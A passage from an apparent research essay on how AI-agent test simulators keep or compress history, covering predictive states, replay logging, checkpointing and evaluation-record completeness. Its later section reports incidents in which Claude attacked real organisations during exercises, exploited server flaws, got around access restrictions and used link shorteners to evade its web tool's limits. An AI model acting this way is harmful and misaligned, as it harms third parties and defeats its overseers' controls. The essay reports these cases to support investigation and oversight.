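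The flood rates don't determine what would have happened in one past run, because they leave out the evidence from that run. They don't even determine what share of the original agent's floods the correction would have prevented. With the same random draws, that share is 0.27 × 0.81 / 0.490, or 45 per cent, in the tank with a pump and a valve, but 0.37 × 0.81 / 0.490, or 61 per cent, in the tank with the single random number U, which has the same interface.

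A predictive simulator also can't give the rate of a harm that is missing from its outcomes. If the flood damages a neighbour's cellar and the agent never finds out, compression based on the agent's observations may remove the cellar. Testers can avoid this by adding the damage to the outcomes before compression, while hiding that part from the agent. Rosas and colleagues' definition is compatible with this, since it lets an outcome combine what the agent observes with a reward signal.

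The same method can preserve a record of some causes. Suppose the simulator reports at every step whether the pump failed, and only the tester sees the report. The simulator still needs just two states, dry and flooded, because the report doesn't affect what happens next. But the tester can tell from the log whether the tank would have flooded with the valve shut. Testers can therefore use a predictive simulator to answer a question about a single run if they know beforehand which fact they will need and make it one of the outcomes.

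### Environments that can be rebuilt

In some environments, a tester can work out everything that happened from a small record. If each state can be worked out from the next state and the action between them, as with the robot that only moves cards between the top and the back of the deck, the final state and the actions are enough. If the environment is deterministic, the starting state and the actions are enough.

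Boyd and colleagues describe an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a grid and stays where it is if it tries to cross the edge. If it is at the right-hand edge after a move to the right, it may have been there already or one square to the left, so the tester can't always work backwards from its final position. But the tester can work out its whole path from its starting position and its moves. Because nothing about the moves is random, the tester can also work out where the agent would have gone after a different move.

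If the environment is deterministic, a tester can run thousands of tests in a compressed simulator, save only the actions, and replay the harmful runs in a detailed one. If the starting state is the same, the outcomes will match, and the detailed simulator will show the hidden events that led to them.

This works less well when the environment is random, because the same actions can have different outcomes. The tester could repeat the actions in the detailed simulator until the outcomes match the original ones. For a flood in the first step with the valve open, this takes 2.7 attempts on average. Each match gives one possible cause, and over many matches the valve alone is the cause 73 per cent of the time. If the original outcomes had a one-in-a-million chance, the tester would need a million attempts on average.

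Both shortcuts require the tester to keep the version of the detailed simulator that matches the original run. They also require the environment to be as deterministic as it seems. In the replay experiments on simulated apps, saving the seed alone didn't guarantee this.

### Trained simulators are rarely minimal

Some simulators are neural networks trained to predict, such as language models that imitate a terminal. Training doesn't force these networks to be as small as possible, so they may keep information that the ε-transducer would discard.

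There is good evidence that networks trained to predict learn at least what prediction requires. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. They then looked for a linear map from the network's internal activations to the belief state of an ideal observer. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, which the researchers recovered from the activations.

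Another of their processes outputs two random digits and then a third that shows whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-digit forecasts much less well (0.31). The network therefore represented distinctions that matter only for later digits, although the researchers had to combine several layers to find them.

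*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) cites evidence of the same geometry in recurrent networks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues then found it in six open language models, as they report in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They prompted the language models with sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear formulas recovered the belief states from the activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented the belief state with the representation of an unrelated belief, the language models' predictions became much worse.

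A network that represents belief states may also keep other information about the sequence it read, and one result from Balcells and colleagues suggests that this happens. They also tried to recover the beliefs of an observer who read the same sequence but assumed a different process from the same family, and could do so notably better from the activations than from the correct belief states. The activations therefore contained more about the sequence than those belief states did, at least in a form that a linear formula can use.

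### Different states for different inputs

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard assumptions, a transformer almost surely gives every possible input a different hidden state at its last position. The ε-transducer gives the same state to all histories with the same forecast, so such a transformer is never minimal in this sense.

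The proof uses the distance between the final states of two different inputs, as a function of the network's parameters. Because the network consists of sufficiently smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Some parameters give the two inputs different final states, which rules out the first case. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of being in that set, and ordinary training steps don't move them into it. Since there are finitely many inputs up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

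The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of inputs on real models and found no pair with the same final state. They then recovered 100 inputs of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states of GPT-2, a small model. Their method starts at the first position, tries possible tokens until one produces the recorded state, and moves to the next position.

To recover the whole run with this method, a tester needs the hidden state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. In one of the models that Balcells and colleagues tested, each state contains 4,096 numbers, while the token at that position is a single number, so saving the text would take much less space than saving the states.

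The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. With unlimited precision, one number could store any alarm log as digits after the decimal point. If the computer rounds that number to three digits, only the first three entries survive. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no identical states at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. The states for the inputs that are hardest to tell apart also got closer together as inputs got longer.

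Two states can be different and still be very hard to decode. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze existing language models and trained a second network to reconstruct their input from the last hidden state:

| Model | Tokens recovered from 16-token inputs | Tokens recovered from 512-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 1 billion parameters | 35% | 5% |
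| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 36% | 6% |

A smaller transformer trained to predict the next token had a recovery rate of 5.0 per cent at 512 tokens, compared with 4.7 per cent for an untrained one. When Badger instead trained networks to reproduce their input, recovery rose to between 34 and 77 per cent, depending on the design. Training a network to predict the next token therefore seems to do little to make it store its input in an accessible form. A better decoder might recover more, so the 5 per cent doesn't measure everything the state contains.

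Even perfect recovery would return only the data the network had received. If the network was trained on the tank's valve settings and alarms, Funes keeps all of that data too.

### Context and fixed-size memory

A transformer can look back at earlier positions in its context, which removes the pressure to compress the past into its last hidden state, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. When a language model imitates a terminal, its context already contains the commands and replies, so a tester can read them. This works only until the conversation no longer fits in the context or the software replaces part of it with a summary.

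Teoh and colleagues consider the lack of compression a weakness, because networks that rely on looking things up may generalise poorly. They train a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token, and prove that if this training succeeds perfectly, each hidden state contains everything needed to predict the future. The proof doesn't require the state to discard anything, but the representations became more compact in their experiments. So developers have reasons to remove the surplus information that an investigator might hope to find.

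A recurrent simulator has to carry the past in a state of fixed size. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives an upper limit on how many items such a model can recall:

n ≤ B / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

Here B is the size of the state in bits, V is the number of possible tokens and ε is the permitted error rate. With a million bits, 65,536 possible tokens and an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is about 75,000 items. On a longer run, the model must lose some information, however well developers train it.

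Real models may recall much less than their size allows. *On Memory* (2025) compares ways of giving a learned world model a memory of earlier images. Quadrupling the size of one type of recurrent state didn't reliably improve recall. The images were slightly more accurate after 20 steps but less accurate after 10 and 50. Another recurrent design did better at 10 steps than either size of the first, so how a model uses its memory also matters.

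### Approximation and rare harms

The guarantees for predictive simulators hold only if the interface is exact, and Rosas and colleagues don't expect exact reproduction to help testers much in practice.

A tester can sometimes save effort without approximating. Boyd and colleagues track horizontal and vertical position on their grid with two transducers. On a 100-by-100 grid, each needs only 100 states, while a single transducer would need 10,000. Boyd and colleagues also work out when parts of such a network can merge without changing the interface.

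Once these savings run out, a simulator can save more memory by merging histories whose forecasts are nearly the same. In Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Shai describes the trade-off as a curve that gives the best possible accuracy for each amount of memory. Riechers suspects that the largest language models already store a lossy version of their belief states. But a tester who measures average accuracy can overlook rare harms, because they barely affect the average.

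Suppose the tank's wall is worn in 1 per cent of steps under ordinary use. A worn wall has a 0.01 chance of bursting in each step, and a sound wall never bursts. Merging the two conditions gives a state with a burst chance of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per step. The merged simulator has the right average burst rate for ordinary use, and it loses only about 0.0007 bits of information about whether the wall will burst in the next step.

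Suppose an agent overfills the tank and keeps the wall worn for a hundred steps. The true chance of a burst is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, but the merged simulator gives 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 1 per cent. Its per-step burst chance reflects how ordinary agents treat the tank, so it is badly wrong for the agent that most needs testing. An exact simulator would work for both ordinary agents and this one.

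A tester can instead require a limit that holds for every agent. If merging never shifts more than a fraction δ of the probability of the next outcome and state, it can change the chance of harm within T steps by at most T × δ. But rare harms require a very small δ. If a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 runs of 100 steps, estimating its rate to within half the true value would require a δ of at most 0.0000005. It may be more practical to set a strict limit on errors that affect serious harm and a looser one on other errors.

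Approximation also makes the history useful for prediction again. With the merged tank, the state no longer records whether the wall is worn, but a log of repeated overfilling is evidence that it is. Saved runs can therefore expose errors in the simulator. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis study, a patient's full record showed that the learned simulator was missing a glucose variable.

### The record each question needs

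The entries below assume that the simulator is accurate and contains the events the question is about.

| Question | Least record needed | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this agent cause harm, and does a fix lower the rate? | No record of past runs, if harm is among the simulator's outcomes | The two-state simulator |
| From which states is harm likely? | No record of past runs | The two-state simulator |
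| When did the harm in this run begin? | The outcomes, with their times | The step at which the alarm began |
| What hidden state was the environment in earlier? | The state saved at that step, or the starting state and actions if the environment is deterministic | Which of the four states the tank was in |
| Would another action have prevented this harm? | The starting state, the actions and the random draws, including any that only the other action would use | For a flood in the first step with the valve open, whether the pump failed |
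| Did something the agent read cause its action? | The environment's state and the agent's visible history at that step, with the same agent available to continue | The tank's state and the messages the agent had received |

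## What does keeping the history cost, and how can the cost be cut?

To explain a single run, a tester needs a record of it. A predictive simulator's state can stay the same size however long the run lasts, but a record usually grows with every step. How fast it must grow depends on how random the environment is.

### The smallest possible record

The entropy H(L) of a block of L outcomes is the smallest average number of bits that can store the block without loss, however good the compression. In a stationary process, each new outcome adds at least the entropy rate h, because that much uncertainty remains even for somebody who knows all the earlier outcomes. The first few outcomes add more, since an observer who has just started doesn't yet know what state the process is in. Over a long run, these extra amounts add up to the excess entropy E, so

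H(L) ≈ E + h × L.

The random insertion process outputs the units 11, 001 and 011. Choosing a unit takes one coin toss, and half the time a second, so each unit carries 1.5 bits on average. The units average 2.5 digits, so h is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 bits per digit, the value that Crutchfield and colleagues give. With E at 1.25 bits, the history holds about 601 bits after 1,000 digits and about 600,000 bits after a million, while the predictive state stays at 1.52 bits.

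A record stops growing once nothing unpredictable happens. If the tank's valve stays shut, the alarm's whole history is the step at which it started. The entropy of that step number is 0.469 / 0.10, or about 4.7 bits, even if the run goes on forever. But a tester who wants to know whether the pump would have held in each later step needs another 0.47 bits per step.

These amounts are trivial, since 600,000 bits is 75 kilobytes. Records take up a lot of storage when a tester saves the entire state of a large environment at every step, even though most of that state follows from earlier steps.

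If a simulator uses a pseudorandom generator, a tester can store the seed instead of the history. A 64-bit seed and the program are enough to rebuild all 1,000 digits of the random insertion process, which would hold 601 bits if they were truly random. The seed can be shorter than that because it can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different runs, so the runs have at most 64 bits of entropy. The tester saves storage but has to rerun the program to recover the history.

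### Logging only what can't be recomputed

The usual way to keep records small is to save whatever a program can't work out again and rebuild the rest. For a test of a language-model agent, this means saving

- the environment's starting state
- the exact versions of the simulator, the tools and the software around the model
- the seeds, and the position in each random sequence if the record starts in the middle of a run
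- the model's outputs, which contain the agent's actions
- everything that came from outside, such as web pages, messages from people and clock readings.

Running the software again then reproduces the files, databases and screens at any later step. Leaving out even a small item can spoil the result, as the missing random position did in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test. The software described in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* also ties each run to a model version, a grader and an execution budget. It excludes a run from training if it can't match what the model saw, what happened in the environment and the final grade.

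Programmers have long debugged ordinary software this way. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that Mozilla developed for its Firefox browser. A processor does almost the same thing every time it gets the same instructions and data, so rr records the data the program receives from the operating system and the moments at which the system interrupts the program or switches between its threads. To replay the run, rr executes the program again and supplies the recorded data at the same points.

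The researchers measured the cost on a laptop. Times in the table are multiples of a normal run without recording:

| Task | Time to record | Time to replay | Compressed log per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49 | 0.72 | 19.0 MB |
| Firefox tests | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.8 MB |
| Samba network test | 1.57 | 1.23 | 6.9 MB |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 | 0.08 MB |
| Building software in parallel | 7.85 | 11.93 | 15.8 MB |

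The last task slows down because rr runs only one thread at a time, to avoid recording how threads on different processor cores interfere with each other. Restricting the build to one core made it 3.36 times as slow even without rr. The build also starts 2,430 processes, most of them too short-lived to benefit from rr's faster way of recording.

At these rates, a day's work would produce between 7 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes of logs. O'Callahan and colleagues say storage has not been a problem in practice, but *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) calls rr's logs quite large. It proposes recording only the messages between a program's threads and the order in which the threads run. The log is then smaller, but the replay no longer controls other sources of randomness.

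Although a log like rr's shows what happened at any moment of a run, it can't show what would have happened after a different action. This limitation matters more for diagnosis than the log's size. During replay, rr doesn't open files or contact servers, because it already has the results. If a tester changed the program's behavior and it tried to read a file that it hadn't read in the original run, the log wouldn't contain the file's contents. Testing a different action requires a boundary that encloses the simulator as well as the agent, so that the simulator can compute a reply.

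### How far apart should snapshots be?

Rebuilding the state at step 9,000 from the starting state means re-running 9,000 steps. Saving snapshots during the run reduces the number of steps to re-run but takes more storage. In a run of 10,000 steps with a snapshot every 100, the tester stores 100 snapshots and re-runs at most 99 steps to reach any given state.

The best spacing depends on how often anybody will look. Suppose a run has T steps, a snapshot costs as much as re-running c steps, and testers will go back to a random step of the run q times on average. With a snapshot every k steps, the total cost is about

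c × T / k + q × k / 2,

which is lowest when k = √(2cT / q). If c is 1 and somebody will look once at each run of 10,000 steps, the best spacing is about 141 steps. If somebody looks at only one run in a hundred, it is about 1,414. Most test runs never need an investigation, so a complete log with only a few snapshots is usually the better bargain.

Some questions can be answered by checking only a few states. For example, a tester may want to find the step after which no action could have saved the run. Once a run is beyond saving it stays that way, so the tester can check the middle of the run and then repeatedly halve the part that contains the turning point. With 100 snapshots taken 100 steps apart, the tester needs about seven checks to find the right block and about seven more to find the step within it. Only the checks within the block require re-running steps, and they re-run fewer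 than 700 in total.

Other calculations, such as smoothing, need every state, from last to first. Smoothing's backward pass uses the probabilities from every step of the forward pass. With evenly spaced snapshots, the tester re-runs the last block of 100 steps, keeps its states until they have been used, and then does the same for the block before. The computer runs almost every step twice, counting the first pass, and holds up to 199 states at once.

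**Binomial checkpointing** needs fewer snapshots because it moves them during the calculation. Suppose there are six states, numbered 0 to 5, and room for two snapshots, one of which holds state 0. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run forward to state 3 and save it.
2. Run on to state 5 and use it. Return to state 3, run to state 4 and use that, then use state 3 itself.
3. Delete the snapshot of state 3. Run from state 0 to state 1, save it, and run on to state 2.
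4. Use states 2, 1 and 0.

No step runs more than twice. In general, s snapshots (including the starting state) are enough for

N(s, r) = (s + r)! / (s! × r!)

states if no step may run more than r times. To see why, consider the moment when the tester saves the first new snapshot. The later part of the run now has s − 1 snapshots available and r runs per step. The earlier part will have all s snapshots again, but each of its steps has already run once. Therefore

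N(s, r) = N(s − 1, r) + N(s, r − 1),

which is the rule for building Pascal's triangle of binomial coefficients. For 10,000 states, it gives the following requirements:

| Most times any step runs | Snapshots needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 140 |
| 3 | 38 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 |

The method works only if re-running a step always gives the same result. Where it doesn't, a snapshot is the only way to get an earlier state back.

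### Snapshots of an agent's computer

A snapshot of a language-model agent's workspace has to include the files and the memory of the running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents repaired software, each step changed on average 12.2 per cent of the program's memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files, so copying everything each time is wasteful.

Their system saves only the changes. For files, it makes the current layer read-only and adds an empty layer on top for all later edits. To restore an earlier version, it switches to an earlier stack of layers. For memory, it makes a frozen copy of the program that shares all unchanged pages with the live one.

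Saving a state this way took 10.83 milliseconds, which didn't slow the agent down because it was waiting for the language model's next reply. Restoring a state took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the system had discarded the frozen copy and had to use the version on disk. Two existing systems that save a whole virtual machine needed about a second to save a state and half a second to restore it. Restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds.

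A 14-second wait matters little to someone investigating one failure, but it adds up when a tester wants many continuations from the same point. Preparing 500 of them would take about two hours by repeating the actions and about one second with the fast snapshots, not counting the time to run the continuations.

Dong and colleagues built the system for agents that try several solutions and return to the most promising one. With no limit on the frozen copies, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original size within 28 snapshots. One remedy is to delete snapshots that the search can no longer reach, but an investigator might want those, for example to find out why the agent abandoned a harmless approach.

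Another remedy, which suits investigators better, is to skip the memory snapshot after steps that only read or search files and record the command instead. In a typical run, 77 per cent of the snapshots followed such steps. To restore one of these steps, the system goes back to the last full snapshot and repeats the commands since then. This again recomputes state instead of storing it, but here the software decides at each step, based on what the agent did.

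The snapshots cover only the agent's workspace. If the agent changed a database on another company's server, restoring the workspace doesn't undo the change. Testers who simulate the server can include it in the snapshot.

### Choosing the questions in advance

A tester who knows in advance which question they will ask can often avoid keeping a growing record. They add a **marker** to the simulator's state, a small variable that holds the current answer and is updated as the run proceeds.

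In the tank, one flag is enough to record whether the valve alone caused the flood. The simulator then has three states: dry, flooded by the valve alone, and flooded in some other way. For a flood in the first step with the valve open, the flag preserves 0.84 of the 1.08 bits lost by merging the three flooded states. The remaining 0.24 bits concern whether the pump failed alone or together with the valve. The flag stays the same size however long the run is, while recording the step at which the flood began would take 14 bits in a run of 10,000 steps.

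The tester has to add the flag before removing the pump from the simulator. The flag also has to be an outcome that only the tester sees, or bisimulation would merge the two flooded states again.

A tester can even use markers to answer some counterfactual questions, such as whether the tank would have stayed dry with the valve shut throughout. The simulator can run a second tank alongside the first, with the same pump but a valve that never opens, and use one more bit to store whether it has flooded. At the end of the run, the tester can read the answer from that bit without needing the random draws or a replay.

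Each such copy covers only one alternative. Ten steps allow 1,024 sequences of valve settings, and a tester who wants to know about all of them is better off saving the draws. The joint-state matrix for inferring a run's starting state is similarly limited, because its size stays constant only if the tester picks the starting point beforehand.

A marker helps only with questions that somebody foresaw. A flag for the valve doesn't show whether the pump was already losing pressure, or whether somebody had switched off a second alarm. To answer those questions afterwards, the tester needs a full log and the detailed simulator, so that they can add a new marker and rerun the recorded actions and random draws. Markers are therefore best for harms that testers already know about and expect to count in thousands of runs.

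### An incident found seven months later

In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the prompts to Claude stated that the exercises had no internet access. Anyone who believed this would have seen no point in a marker for "attacked a real company."

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate independently.

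Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Keeping history therefore also requires resources to search it. The simple first pass could rule out 98 per cent of the transcripts only because they still contained the addresses.

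Anthropic also used the records to correct its own diagnosis. In July, it had said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. In September, with added evidence from the models' internal activations and from experiments with continued transcripts, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements.

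One of the models had stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real, but in most of the new continuations from its transcript, it carried on attacking. The transcript alone would have made the model seem more cautious than it was. The researchers needed the model as well as the transcript to find this out, so a company that deletes old models limits what it can learn from old transcripts.

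In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of these actions look harmless in a list of web requests. Opening a shortened link is a workaround only if the tool would have refused the full address, so an investigator also needs to know which limits applied at the time.

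### What evaluation records leave out

In July 2026, Solozobov proposed a metric for this kind of completeness in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*. He asks whether the record behind a safety claim is good enough to reconstruct the decision that the claim is about. Two evaluations may both report that an agent resisted an attack, even if one kept the tool calls, permissions and monitoring data and the other kept little more than "success".

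The full design covers eight properties of a decision:

- what the agent did
- what it had permission to do
- what the monitor saw
- which policy applied
- who or what was responsible
- whether the decision could be replayed under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is enough for the particular claim
- whether the agent might have known that it was being tested.

Each property's score is the share of its required evidence that the record contains. The main score is the lowest score among the properties the claim depends on, because detail about the agent's actions can't make up for missing information about permissions.

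The software that Solozobov released is simpler. It makes twelve checks, gives 1 for evidence that is present, 0.5 for partial evidence and 0 for missing evidence, and takes the average:

| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| Public log of a coding session | 0.458 |
| Public log of web research, with a grade | 0.458 |
| Log from Inspect, a widely used evaluation tool | 0.667 |
| Artificial example with unusually good records | 0.833 |

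None of the three real logs included the exact model version, notes on the policy in force, or notes on how to replay the run with a change. The two public logs also lacked any record of errors and repeated attempts. These two got the same score for different reasons. The coding log had no record of who or what had judged the result, while the research log had only partial records of messages and tool calls. The average is therefore of little use without the list of gaps.

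Three real logs are far too few to show how common these gaps are, and the donors of the two public logs did not intend them as evidence for releasing an agent. Two of the twelve points are for information from outside the log, namely the purpose of the evaluation, which the person running the check supplies, and a statement of limitations, which the software writes. Without these two points, the public logs would score 0.35. Solozobov chose the lists of required evidence without testing them against other investigators' judgment.

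The metric checks only whether evidence is present, not whether a replay works, and Solozobov replayed none of the runs. A record could list a seed and a snapshot and still fail as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's did. But the check takes almost no effort, and developers can use it before a run to spot when a later investigator won't be able to tell which model they tested.

### How long to keep it

The law sets minimum periods for keeping some records. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically (Article 12). Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise (Article 19). Organisations that use the systems have the same duty (Article 26).

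The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

These articles do little to support diagnosis that needs a replay. The logs they require are meant to help identify risks and monitor a system in use, and needn't include snapshots or random draws. The Act also exempts most testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the one from January would have been gone by August.

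The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. This limit rarely matters in a simulator with invented customers, which is another reason to test there. Records of agents working for real people may contain those people's messages, medical details and passwords. They can also reveal how to break into a system. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

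Deleting one person's data is harder when the log is compact, because a compact log contains only what the software can't recompute. Removing a customer's message may therefore make every later step impossible to rebuild. The tester could still restart from a later snapshot, but that snapshot may contain the same message. Replacing names and addresses with invented ones preserves more of the history than deleting the message. If the tester replaces them everywhere, the recorded actions should still work, although a model that continues from the altered text may behave differently than it would have with the original.
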